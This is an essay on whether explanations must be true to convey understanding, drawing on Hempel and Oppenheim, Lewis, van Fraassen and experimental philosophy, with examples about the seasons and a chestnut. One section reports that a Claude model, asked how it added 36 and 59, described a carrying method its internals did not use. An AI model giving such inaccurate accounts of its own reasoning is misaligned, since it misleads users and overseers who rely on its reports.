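# Does an explanation that conveys understanding also have to convey accurate information?

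## Two tests for an answer to a why-question

An explanation, on a common definition, is an answer to a why-question. When people ask why they got sunburned, why a war began or why they failed an exam, they usually want an answer that correctly identifies the cause and makes them feel that they understand it. Good answers often do both. But people can remain puzzled by an accurate answer or be satisfied by a wrong one, so it helps to treat accuracy and the feeling of understanding as separate tests. Carl Hempel, who did much in the twentieth century to make explanation a respectable topic in the philosophy of science, had serious reservations about tying explanation closely to understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

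### What a why-question asks

Someone who asks "Why is Paris warmer in July than in January?" already accepts that Paris is warmer in July and wants to know what makes it so. Philosophers call the accepted fact the explanandum (the thing to explain) and whatever the answer offers to explain it the explanans. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2018) adds that why-questions are contrastive. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil.

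The question of why Paris is warm in July rather than in January includes its foil, January. Changing the foil changes the right answer. Paris is warmer in July than Oslo largely because Oslo lies further north, and the time of year doesn't explain that difference. Most people who ask why-questions leave the foil out. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and nobody else did, or why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, depending on which word the speaker stresses. A famous joke by the bank robber Willie Sutton also depends on a missing foil. Asked why he robbed banks, he replied that banks are where the money is, which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places but not why he robbed anything at all.

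In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners work out the missing foil. They had 200 people in four groups read short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group said what a person who asks "Why did Sally open the window?" has in mind: why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it at all, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

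Four language models took the same test. People's judgments of what could have happened instead accounted for 67 percent of the variation in their choices of foil. The figure was 37 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The models' choices followed their own judgments less closely than people's choices followed theirs, but this does not show that the models misread the questions. Still, an answer that addresses the wrong foil can be true but useless to the person who asked.

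### The two conditions

The informational condition requires an answer to give true information about what the explanandum depends on. This usually means causal dependence, which many philosophers explain through what-if questions. On their view, an answer gives the right sort of information when it helps the listener work out how things would have gone had the circumstances been different. Harding and colleagues build a formal model of explanation on this idea.

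Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan, and Bob asks her why she is so tanned. Write A for her having been in Rome, B for sunshine in Rome, and C for some other cause, such as a visit to a tanning salon. Bob knows how tans come about:

tan = (A and B) or C

Of the eight combinations of A, B and C, five produce a tan, and Bob cannot tell which of the five is actual. Alice says, "Because I was in Rome." In the model, "because" is a claim about causes, so Bob rules out every combination in which her being in Rome did not contribute to the tan. In both of the remaining combinations, the sun shone in Rome, which Alice never mentioned.

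This calculation doesn't depend on whether Alice's answer is true. Suppose she lied, and it rained in Rome all week and she got her tan in a salon. If Bob believes her, her answer still leaves him with the same two possibilities and reduces his uncertainty by the same amount, even though both possibilities are wrong. So if a drop in uncertainty is part of what makes an answer satisfying, a false answer can be as satisfying as a true one.

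The sense-of-understanding condition requires an answer to leave its recipient feeling that they now see why. Whether an answer does so depends on the listener. If Bob already knows that Alice was in Rome, her reply may be true and still leave him wondering why. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, define a good explanation in a way that depends on how far the listener already believes each fact the explainer could offer.

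### Paris in July

Many people would wrongly answer the Paris question by saying that the Earth is nearer the Sun in July. The answer is appealing because everyone knows that a fire feels hotter up close. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?*, a page for schoolchildren, says the idea "makes sense" but rejects it.

The Earth's orbit is slightly oval. The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, at about 147.1 million kilometres, and farthest in early July, at about 152.1 million (*Earth's orbit around the sun*, 2014). In 2026 the dates were January 3 and July 6, according to The Sun Today. The popular answer is therefore backwards. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the planet as a whole receives about 7 percent more of it in early January than in early July.

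What the Paris summer does depend on is the lean of the Earth's axis. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *The Seasons and the Earth's Orbit* puts the angle at 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to the orbit, and the axis points in nearly the same direction all year round. In June and July the northern hemisphere therefore leans toward the Sun, and in December and January it leans away. Paris lies about 49 degrees north, so the height of the noon Sun above its horizon is

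- at the June solstice, 90 − 49 + 23.4 = 64.4 degrees;
- at the December solstice, 90 − 49 − 23.4 = 17.6 degrees.

A steep beam of sunlight spreads over less ground than a slanting one. Ignoring the atmosphere, a square metre of level ground in Paris gets about three times as much sunlight at noon in June as in December (the ratio of the sines of the sun's angles above the horizon), and the June day lasts about twice as long. These effects are much larger than the 7 percent of sunlight that Paris loses in June because the Earth is farther from the sun.

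Someone who has never looked up an orbital distance can still catch the error by considering Sydney. If being closer to the Sun made July warm in Paris, it would also make July warm in Sydney, which is on the same planet, but July is midwinter there. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains both cities' seasons, because when the north leans toward the Sun, the south leans away.

Suppose someone says that Sydney is warmer in January than in July because the Earth is nearer the Sun in January. The Earth is nearer then, and Powerhouse's *Earth Perihelion 4 January 2026*, an Australian sky guide, adds that this makes the southern summer a little hotter than it would otherwise be. But the U.S. Naval Observatory judges the effect too weak to cause the seasons. The answer cites a true fact but greatly overstates how much it explains. An answer has to get both right to meet the informational condition.

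An answer to the Paris question can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. The listener in the table is an adult who finished school long ago and has forgotten most of the astronomy.

| | Satisfying | Unsatisfying |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The Earth's axis leans, so in July the Sun climbs higher over Paris and stays up longer." | "Because of the obliquity of the ecliptic." |
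| **False** | "The Earth is nearer the Sun in July." | "The Moon heats Paris in July." |

Whether an answer satisfies depends on the listener. An astronomer knows that the obliquity of the ecliptic is the tilt of the Earth's axis and may find that phrase a sufficient answer, but will not be satisfied by the answer about distance. That answer is false no matter who hears it, because the Earth is not closer to the Sun in July. Many philosophers would deny that a false but satisfying answer is an explanation at all, though a person who has just accepted one may not notice any difference between it and a true one.

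### The feeling, the belief and genuine understanding

This person may "understand" why Paris is warm in July in one sense of the word. Van Camp (2013), in *Explaining understanding (or understanding explanation)*, distinguishes three senses. The feeling of understanding is the "aha" that may come with an answer. The belief of understanding is taking oneself to understand, with or without the "aha". Genuine understanding is that belief when it matches the world, much as a true belief is a belief that matches a fact.

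Van Camp gives the example of Santa Claus. As a child, Van Camp believed that Santa brought the presents under the tree, and so wrongly believed that he understood how they got there. Learning the truth came with an "aha" that has long since faded, but he still understands. So someone can understand something without having the feeling, and the answer about the Earth's distance shows that they can also have the feeling when they don't understand.

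People cannot reliably tell these states apart by introspection, so the practical way to find genuine understanding is to ask a new question, such as what would happen if the Earth's axis were upright. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory, there would be no seasons, but someone who thinks the seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun should expect them to continue as before. Van Camp would caution that correct answers are only a sign of understanding, just as a good exam result is only a sign of knowledge.

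A true answer does not guarantee genuine understanding either. A listener may hear that the axis leans, feel satisfied, and conclude that the lean warms Paris by bringing it closer to the Sun. It does bring Paris closer at noon, by less than 4,000 kilometres between midwinter and midsummer, out of some 150 million. The question about Sydney would not catch this listener out, because the lean also takes Sydney further away. Asking how much closer Paris gets would. (Philosophers disagree over whether genuine understanding is factive, meaning that one can have it only of what is true, and psychologists have run experiments on what sets off the feeling.)

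### Asking a language model why

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on large amounts of text sets billions of numbers inside it, which the program uses to compute how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nobody writes the steps a model follows to solve a given problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that its Claude models learn in training as inscrutable even to the company's developers.

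A user can ask such a program a why-question about the world or about the program's own output. *ELI-Why* (2025) uses questions of the first kind, and has models answer them as an expert would for a reader with, say, an elementary-school or a high-school education. Miller gives an example of the second kind, in which an imagined program sorts pictures of insects and spiders, and a user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal in the picture has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six.

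That reply is correct zoology, but it is a correct account of the program only if the number of legs decided the label. Miller can stipulate that it did, because the program is imaginary. A real program might have learned to respond to the web in the background, in which case the reply would still be right about spiders but wrong about the program. A rationale is text that a model produces as the reason for an answer or a fact, and a self-explanation is a rationale about why the model gave its output. A single passage can be both, and it can meet the informational condition as an answer about the world but fail it as an answer about the model.

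*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's summary, when the model adds 36 and 59, one part works toward a rough total while another handles the last digits. If a user then asks how it reached 95, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This explanation is correct about why 36 and 59 make 95 but false about how the model got there.

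One might object that this asks too much. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that a model's justification is just more output, produced from a text that already contains the answer, and that people also explain their remarks in terms of content rather than by reporting the activity of their neurons. The comparison is fair, and a user who asks about a sum does not want a list of billions of computations. But "I carried the 1" is also an explanation in terms of content, and the step it names is not what the tracing found the model doing. The problem is not limited to arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible and may bear no relation to the computation that produced those decisions.

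The evidence needed to check a rationale therefore depends on which question it answers. We can check that 36 and 59 make 95 by adding them, and we can check the claim about the Earth in July against a table of orbital distances. To check whether a model carried the 1, we have to examine its internal computation, or change its input and see what happens to the answer.

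## Does an explanation have to be true?

Carl Hempel thought that an explanation has to be true. He gave his reasons in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), a paper with Paul Oppenheim that set the terms for most later work on the question. The paper treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are the explanans and whose conclusion is a sentence describing the thing to be explained.

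### Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions

Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. Some sentences in this explanation state particular circumstances, namely that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and is now in hot water. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

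An argument of this kind must meet four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the argument does not go through without them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim rejected a weaker version of the fourth condition, which would require only good evidence for an explanation's premises. The weaker version may seem more reasonable, since good evidence is all scientists can ever have. But eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. If good evidence were enough, and they had it, then phlogiston was the correct explanation of fire until new evidence counted against it. Hempel and Oppenheim think this misdescribes such cases, because we say that the old account only seemed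 correct.

An argument that meets the first three conditions is a potential explanation, and if its premises are also true, it is an actual explanation. The phlogiston account was at best a potential explanation. The claim that Paris is warm in July because the Earth is then nearer the Sun also becomes a potential explanation once someone adds a law about heat and distance.

Sintonen, in *Explanation*, restates the formal version. A theory T and a statement of particular fact C explain E when

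- T is a theory (which, in Hempel and Oppenheim's usage, means that it is true);
- C is true;
- E follows from T and C together;
- some set of basic observations, compatible with T, would establish C without also establishing E.

If T and C don't have to be true, the definition becomes that of a potential explanation. The last clause rules out explaining E by repeating it. Sintonen argues that this clause formally excludes what any listener would reject in conversation, an answer that contains only what they already knew when they asked.

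Few everyday answers meet all four conditions. For example, the answer that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed mentions no laws, and nobody could have predicted the accident from the high-speed blowout alone. Hempel and Oppenheim call such answers incomplete. Sometimes the missing part is obvious, as when someone explains that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was dropped in hot tea. In other cases, such as tracing an artist's style to a neurosis, they think the answer may only suggest where researchers should look. Calling the tyre answer incomplete seems harsh, because someone who hears it learns something true about why the car overturned, even if they could not have predicted the accident from it.

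### Information about causes

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, gives that person credit. His example is also a crash, caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. These causes have causes of their own, including the driver's upbringing and his grandmother's birth. Lewis calls the whole structure the causal history of the crash, and he argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history.

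Naming a cause is one way to do this, but an explainer can give less information than that. "Just coincidence" explains why a CIA man was present when a head of state died suddenly, because the listener learns that no plot was involved. Lewis finds a little information even in the old joke about a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's answer rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give every customer a real sleeping drug.

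Nobody could state the whole causal history of anything, so every answer to a why-question is partial. A vague answer can be true but weak, because it rules out few of the ways the event might have come about. A false answer is misinformation, but Lewis thinks some false answers are closer to the truth than others. One answer may be closer because more of its separate claims are true, for instance, or because the actual world is more like a world in which that answer would be true.

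Lewis declines to say whether a false answer is a bad explanation or no explanation, since people will say either. That weakens Hempel and Oppenheim's appeal to ordinary usage, but Lewis is just as strict as they are about what makes an answer good. He imagines someone who thinks that a good explanation of any current event must reveal the sinister doings of the CIA. Lewis says we should tell this man whether the CIA was involved, and he gives a false answer no credit for being the one the man wanted. Similarly, he thinks a good answer shows that an event was to be expected, or that its causes were familiar, only when this is true.

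The thesis has trouble with events that seem to have no cause of the right kind. A star may stop collapsing because physics allows no denser state, although nothing pushes back. Lewis replies that this is still information about causes, namely that the stopping had none beyond those of the collapse. The reply is consistent, but it relies on a very broad idea of causal information.

Peter Railton measures explanations against an ideal text, a complete account of how an event came about that includes every causal step, the laws behind each step and the theory behind the laws. If chance is involved, as in the decay of a uranium atom, the text gives the probability of the event and adds that it happened. Nobody needs to write such a text. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the text contains.

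A simple example shows how this works and why the reduction in uncertainty has to be accurate. Suppose an investigator knows that the road was icy, but not whether the tyre was bald or whether the driver was drunk. She thinks the four possible combinations are equally likely. In fact, the tyre was bald and the driver was sober. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

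| What she hears and believes | Possibilities left | Bits gained | What she now has right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tyre was bald or the driver was drunk, or both." | 3 | 0.4 | Neither point settled |
| "The tyre was bald." | 2 | 1 | The tyre |
| "The tyre was bald and the driver was sober." | 1 | 2 | Both |
| "The tyre was bald and the driver was drunk." | 1 | 2 | The tyre, but not the driver |

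If we judged answers only by how much they reduced uncertainty, the partly false answer in the last row would beat "The tyre was bald" and tie with the full truth. Alice's lie about Rome had the same advantage. Railton avoids the problem by asking how far a statement enables someone to answer questions about the ideal text accurately. The partly false answer then gets credit for the tyre but none for the driver. It is less clear whether the answer should also lose credit for the mistake. Lewis finds it hard to say whether being more specific makes a false answer any better.

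Lewis and Railton both take the listener into account. Lewis counts "stale news" as a defect in an answer, but one that any act of informing can have, including giving someone directions around the Melbourne tram network. Mahon and colleagues, in a paper in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, make the listener's prior beliefs part of the definition of a good explanation. They start from counterfactual explanations, which identify a fact that, if different, would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have approved her loan if her income had been higher. Suppose she already knows that her income is low but not that the bank has recorded an old debt against her, and a change in either fact would have changed the decision. She then learns more from hearing about the debt.

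Mahon and colleagues use the definition to examine why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well. Such a definition can depend on the listener without making a false answer acceptable. The listener's beliefs affect which fact is worth telling her, but they do not make a debt she never had the reason for the refusal.

### Theories that explain without being true

Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives the questioner a larger role. It analyses a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact in question, such as Adam eating the apple. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, such as Adam eating a pear. The relevance relation fixes what kind of consideration counts as an answer, and it can vary for the same question. If two people ask why blood circulates, the one interested in mechanism wants to hear that the heart pumps it, while the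 one interested in function wants to hear that blood carries oxygen to the tissues. Hempel and Oppenheim would not accept the second answer as an explanation, because nobody can deduce that blood circulates from the fact that circulation is useful.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". Someone who gives it claims that P is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true and that A is relevant. Truth seems as important here as it was for Hempel and Oppenheim. But van Fraassen also holds that saying a theory explains a fact does not imply that the theory is true. He points out that people say Newton's theory explains the tides and Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, while denying that either theory is true.

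These claims are compatible. If A is false, the answer "because A" is false, but the theory that supplied the answer may still have had the power to explain. This is close to what Hempel and Oppenheim call a potential explanation. Lewis also allows that a theory may provide explanatory information, correct or incorrect, whether or not the theory is true. Much of the disagreement about truth is therefore a disagreement about when to use the word "explains". (Idealised theories such as the ideal gas law raise a harder problem, because scientists go on using them knowing that they are false.)

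The more serious objection, which Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made in 1987, is that van Fraassen puts no formal limit on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day, and takes astrological influence as the relevance relation. A true description of where the planets stood when Kennedy was born then counts as an answer, even though we learn nothing from it about why he died that day. On van Fraassen's account, any truth can explain any other if the relation is chosen to suit.

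In his book, van Fraassen gives a reply of sorts, that science determines which factors are relevant at all and context only selects among them. Kitcher and Salmon answered that this brings back the problem the theory was supposed to solve, since someone now has to say what makes a factor scientifically relevant.

Lewis can rule out the planets more easily, because for him a contrast only selects from an event's causal history. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he can say that Monash University invited him. He should not say that he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, because that would also have been part of the causal history of a visit to any of the others. But a different contrast cannot add anything to the causal history, so if the planets had no part in Kennedy's death, no contrast will make them relevant.

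Sintonen, who also thinks that philosophers should study explanations as answers that people give each other, requires that the explanandum be true because the answer is true. He adds that we cannot always tell from a why-question whether it has an answer. For example, the right response to "Why did this uranium atom split?" may be that it just did, and only physics can settle whether that is the right response.

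Harding and colleagues also put communication at the centre of their account, but they do not accept the broader view, which they trace to van Fraassen's influence, that nothing distinguishes explanation from other communication. Their model still ties explanation to causal dependence. According to all these replies, context determines which true thing to say, but what the explanandum depends on is a fact about the world. This seems right, so the importance of context is no argument against the informational condition.

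### How-possibly explanations

Some answers explain how something could have happened without showing that it did happen that way. The historian and philosopher William Dray drew attention to them in 1957 with a story about a baseball commentary. Listeners hear that a ball is going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. They wonder how he could have reached it, because the fence is twenty feet tall. The answer is that he had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform.

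The answer removes the puzzle without showing that the fielder had to catch the ball, so it fails Hempel and Oppenheim's first condition. But it is true, because he did climb the ladder. Later writers mostly use "how-possibly explanation" for a more speculative account of how an event might have happened, when nobody knows whether it happened that way.

Sintonen's example of a why-question about a cracked car radiator can test whether an explanation has to be true. Suppose the owner finds the crack puzzling because she had put antifreeze in. A mechanic suggests that the mixture could have been too weak and frozen overnight, but then looks more closely and finds that a stone went through the radiator. The claim that the radiator cracked because the coolant froze is false, but it may still be true that the coolant could have frozen and cracked it.

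On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the frozen coolant is only a potential explanation, and even that requires someone to supply the laws about freezing water. Lewis could say that the mere possibility of freezing carries very little information about the actual causal history, though it may correct the owner's false belief that antifreeze rules out frost damage. Sintonen describes the potential explanation of such an event as a list of possible causes, so the mechanic has added one item to the list without identifying it as the actual cause. Van Fraassen could add that the physics of freezing explains how a radiator cracks, whatever happened to this one.

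Even so, a how-possibly explanation like the mechanic's has to be accurate about what could have caused the event. If the coolant could not have frozen at the temperature that night, he has not explained how the radiator could have cracked. Even an accurate how-possibly explanation can mislead someone who takes it as an account of what actually caused the event.

### Making understanding the test

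If people want explanations so that they can understand things, one might define an explanation as whatever produces understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim opposed this definition. They distinguished a feeling of "empathic familiarity" from theoretical understanding, which is seeing the thing being explained as a case of a general regularity.

They argued that the feeling is not necessary, because many good explanations appeal to unfamiliar things. The law of gravitation, for example, is less familiar than the falling bodies it explains. The feeling is not sufficient either. If a town's morale collapses after long bombing, we feel that we understand why, but we would feel the same if the town became defiant instead. We therefore cannot learn from the feeling why one of these outcomes happened.

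*Explanation classification depends on understanding* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2018) presents Hempel and Oppenheim's argument as a dilemma. If understanding is subjective, it should not be a condition for an explanation. If it is objective, it amounts to knowing an explanation of Hempel and Oppenheim's kind, so requiring it adds nothing. Lewis makes a similar point about his own theory. If understanding why an event happened means having information about its causal history, then of course a good explanation produces understanding, because it gives people that information.

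In work from 2013 and 2014, Daniel Wilkenfeld replies that the dilemma leaves out a kind of understanding that is neither a feeling nor the possession of an explanation. He takes understanding to be an ability. Someone who understands a thing can adjust their mental representation of it to draw useful conclusions about new cases or to act on them. This ability is objective in that a person can be wrong about having it, and Wilkenfeld can describe it without first defining explanation. He then defines explanations by their function, as the sort of thing that produces this ability in the right way and under the right circumstances.

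On this functional account, an explanation has to be true only if the ability requires true representations. A false representation might be useful enough for many purposes. The account therefore resolves the dilemma but still leaves open how much falsehood an explanation can contain.

Skow (2018), in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, attacks the slogan that explanation is what produces understanding by separating two things it might mean. One is that anyone who knows the answer to a why-question understands why. Skow says this is false. For example, a patient may know from her pharmacist that grapefruit strengthens her medicine because it blocks an enzyme, but have no idea what an enzyme does.

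Alternatively, the slogan might mean that whenever someone answers a why-question by explaining something to an audience, the audience comes to understand it. Skow argues that this reading is useless for judging theories of explanation, because those theories are about what counts as an answer to a why-question. Communicating the answer is a separate problem. This is only a minor objection to Wilkenfeld if his subject is the act of explaining, but it does mean that an audience's failure to understand an answer is not by itself evidence that the answer is wrong.

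Peter Achinstein, by contrast, thinks philosophers should start with the act of explaining. In his 1983 account, a speaker explains something by saying words intended to make it understandable, believing that they express a correct answer. The speaker must also intend the audience to understand it by coming to know that the answer is correct. The speaker may fail to achieve this, or may be wrong about the answer. A doctor who sincerely gives the wrong cause of a fever has still explained the fever, though incorrectly. But if Alice lies that she got her tan in Rome, she has only pretended to explain it, because she doesn't believe her own answer.

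Achinstein allows false explanations, but truth still matters in his account because the speaker aims to give a correct answer. His account need not conflict with Hempel and Oppenheim's if his is about what a speaker does and theirs is about what makes the answer right.

### What people call an explanation

Wilkenfeld's view gets some support from how ordinary people use the word "explanation." In 2014 Jonathan Waskan and colleagues published studies in which people read about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts. Readers agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation when it had made someone understand the bursts than when it merely could do so or was too complex for anyone to follow. But Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo point out that in the more detailed versions of the story, the scientist who understands has also found high-level patterns in the model, so readers may have been responding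 to the patterns rather than the understanding.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's own experiments use simpler stories and a known quirk in how people judge mental states. If a company chairman approves a plan knowing that it will harm the environment, people tend to say that he harmed it intentionally. If the plan will help the environment, they tend to say that he did not help it intentionally. Judgments of what people know shift in a similar way. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reasoned that a shift in judgments of whether someone had given an explanation would suggest that those judgments also depend on beliefs about someone's mental state.

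In one experiment, 292 people read that a vice-president had briefly told the chairman how a new programme would cause a side effect. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the vice-president had offered an explanation. The average was 5.80 when the side effect broke a norm and 5.46 when it did not. Ratings of whether the chairman understood were also higher when the side effect broke a norm, and the effect on the two ratings together was small but statistically significant. Ratings of how likely a faulty audio recorder was to have captured the vice-president's words did not differ significantly between the two cases.

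In a further experiment, with 382 people, the story stated outright whether each man understood why the programme would harm the environment. The effect of breaking a norm disappeared, with averages of 4.40 and 4.33. Understanding itself made a large difference to the ratings:

| | Vice-president understood | Vice-president did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Chairman understood** | 5.70 | 3.93 |
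| **Chairman did not understand** | 4.78 | 3.08 |

Understanding clearly matters to people, but the table does not show that they call something an explanation only if it gives the listener understanding. When the vice-president understood and the chairman did not, the average was still above the midpoint of 4. The speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's, which fits poorly with Wilkenfeld's earlier account because that account focuses on the audience. People may also treat understanding as a sign of a good explanation, but not as part of what an explanation is. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo consider this possibility and think their results count against it.

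A follow-up with 1,253 people compared two ways of asking about the vice-president's words. Average agreement that he had "offered" an explanation was 5.43, compared with 4.78 that what he said "amounted to" one. The gap is at least consistent with Skow's distinction between the act of explaining and the answer.

The vice-president's accuracy did not vary across the company stories. The side effect always occurred, and nothing suggested that he had the mechanism wrong. Testing whether people require an explanation to be true as well as to convey understanding would take a story in which the chairman accepts a mistaken explanation and is sure that he understands.

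## Does understanding have to be of truths?

Someone who accepts a mistaken explanation can feel sure that she understands. Suppose Becky walks into a blacksmith's shop and sees a chestnut explode as he brings his hammer down on it. She concludes that the hammer made it explode. In fact it exploded because the anvil was hot, and the blacksmith, who often plays this game, timed his blow to land a moment after the explosion. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave this story to some of the 154 people in an experiment reported in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*. These readers rated Becky's understanding of why the chestnut exploded very low.

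Their verdict fits the view that understanding is factive, which means that nobody can understand why something happened by believing something false about its cause. Most philosophers who write on the question agree, at least about single events. They disagree about whole subjects, such as the behaviour of gases, which scientists seem to understand with the help of theories they know to be false.

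### Understanding why and understanding a subject

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so from "objectual" understanding, which is understanding a subject or body of information. Duncan Pritchard uses a house fire to show that understanding why requires truth. If the owner blames an arsonist when faulty wiring started the fire, she does not understand why her house burned down.

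*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) gives a similar example. You find the refrigerator dark and warm, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But a short circuit may have stopped it, and someone may then have pulled the plug for fear of fire. One might reply that you still understand that refrigerators stop when they have no electricity. Grimm answers that this is a claim about how the world works, and you could be wrong about it too.

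Lynne Rudder Baker is one of the few who disagree. In her account, understanding why involves knowing what something is and making reasonable sense of it. But an event can make sense to someone who is badly wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes that he caused the fall. His friends and family play along with his delusions, so he has some reason to trust his powers. It would be odd to say that he understands why the stranger fell, so Baker would have to explain why his way of making sense of the fall is unreasonable.

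Understanding a subject involves many beliefs and the connections between them. If all of these had to be true, a historian who was wrong about the date of one raid would not understand the war she had studied for thirty years. Jonathan Kvanvig therefore requires truth only of the beliefs that are central to the subject. On his view, the historian can still understand the war if she is wrong about the raid, but not if she is wrong about who was fighting whom. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, points out that it is hard to say which beliefs are central, and that Kvanvig has worried about this too.

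According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, so we can account for it with just a theory of explanation and a theory of knowledge. If he is right, understanding requires truth, because the explanation must be correct and we can only know what is true.

### Getting it right by luck

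Knowledge requires more than a true belief. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is, because she is right only by luck. Kvanvig thinks understanding is compatible with this kind of luck. He imagines a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Her book is accurate, but most of the others on the shelf are full of errors, and she had no reason to choose this one. Kvanvig says she understands the Comanche dominance, even if she doesn't know why it happened, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together.

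Grimm disagrees, and he invented Becky's chestnut to show why. In his version, the blacksmith usually relies on the anvil's heat to shatter the chestnut, but on the day Becky visits, the anvil is cold and the hammer shatters it. She identifies the cause correctly, though on almost any other visit she would have been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, for the same reason she doesn't know why.

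Pritchard takes a position between the two. He thinks someone can understand despite luck in her surroundings, as when she happens to consult the only honest witness to a fire. But she can't understand if luck comes between her belief and the fact, as when a witness tries to deceive her with a story that happens to be true.

Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested these intuitions in five experiments. In the experiment with 154 people, some read that the hammer ordinarily breaks the chestnut, and others read a version of Grimm's story in which it does so only this once. Both groups rated Becky's knowledge or understanding highly, with no significant difference between the groups. In another version, Becky has eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what the blacksmith is doing. Her ratings fell to about the middle of the scale but were still well above those she got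 when her belief was false. Ratings of knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly, even when 46 other people answered both questions one after the other.

The results for Kvanvig's own example also failed to support his view. Eighty-two people read about a woman named Rebecca who learns about the Comanche from a history book. Her luck in picking the only accurate book had no significant effect on their ratings. In a stranger version, tested on 98 people, the book's author had hallucinated its contents, which all happened to be true. Ratings of whether Rebecca understood the history fell, but ratings of whether she knew it did not fall significantly, which is the opposite of what Kvanvig's view predicts.

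These lay judgments suggest that people care more about whether Becky is right about the cause than about how she came to her belief, but they can't settle what understanding is. The first experiment also excluded more than a hundred further participants who failed the comprehension questions, though including their answers would not have changed the pattern.

### The case for understanding without truth

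Linda Zagzebski argues that understanding is transparent, meaning that anyone who understands something also understands that she does. If so, understanding can't depend on truth, because a person can't tell by looking inward whether her beliefs match the world. Grimm accepts that something like transparency may hold for understanding concepts, but he denies that it holds for understanding natural phenomena and uses the refrigerator as a counterexample.

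Zagzebski also thinks a falsehood can sometimes give people more understanding than the truth. Her example is the rule that objects falling in a vacuum near the Earth accelerate at 32 feet per second every second. The rule ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth, so it is not strictly true. A true account would have to include the pull of the Moon, the Sun and everything else, and most people would understand less from it.

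Dropping the demand for truth altogether is more radical than saying that a slightly false rule can help, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three problems for it. Students who get a bad grade say that they only thought they understood the subject, which would make no sense if truth didn't matter. On this view, two people who denied everything the other believed about a subject could also understand it equally well, and so could someone whose beliefs all came from a coherent, drug-induced delusion. Wayne Riggs calls what these people have "intelligibility", a grasp of order and pattern without much connection to truth. It may feel just like understanding to the person who has it.

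Catherine Elgin gives the best-known argument that understanding does not have to be of truths. She describes a child who learns in second grade that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. The child's central belief about human evolution is therefore false, but she understands more than someone who thinks humans did not evolve. Similarly, Copernicus held that the Earth travels around the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later physicists gave up the idea of absolute motion. Elgin says each step improved our understanding of the planets, although the central claim of Copernicus's theory was false.

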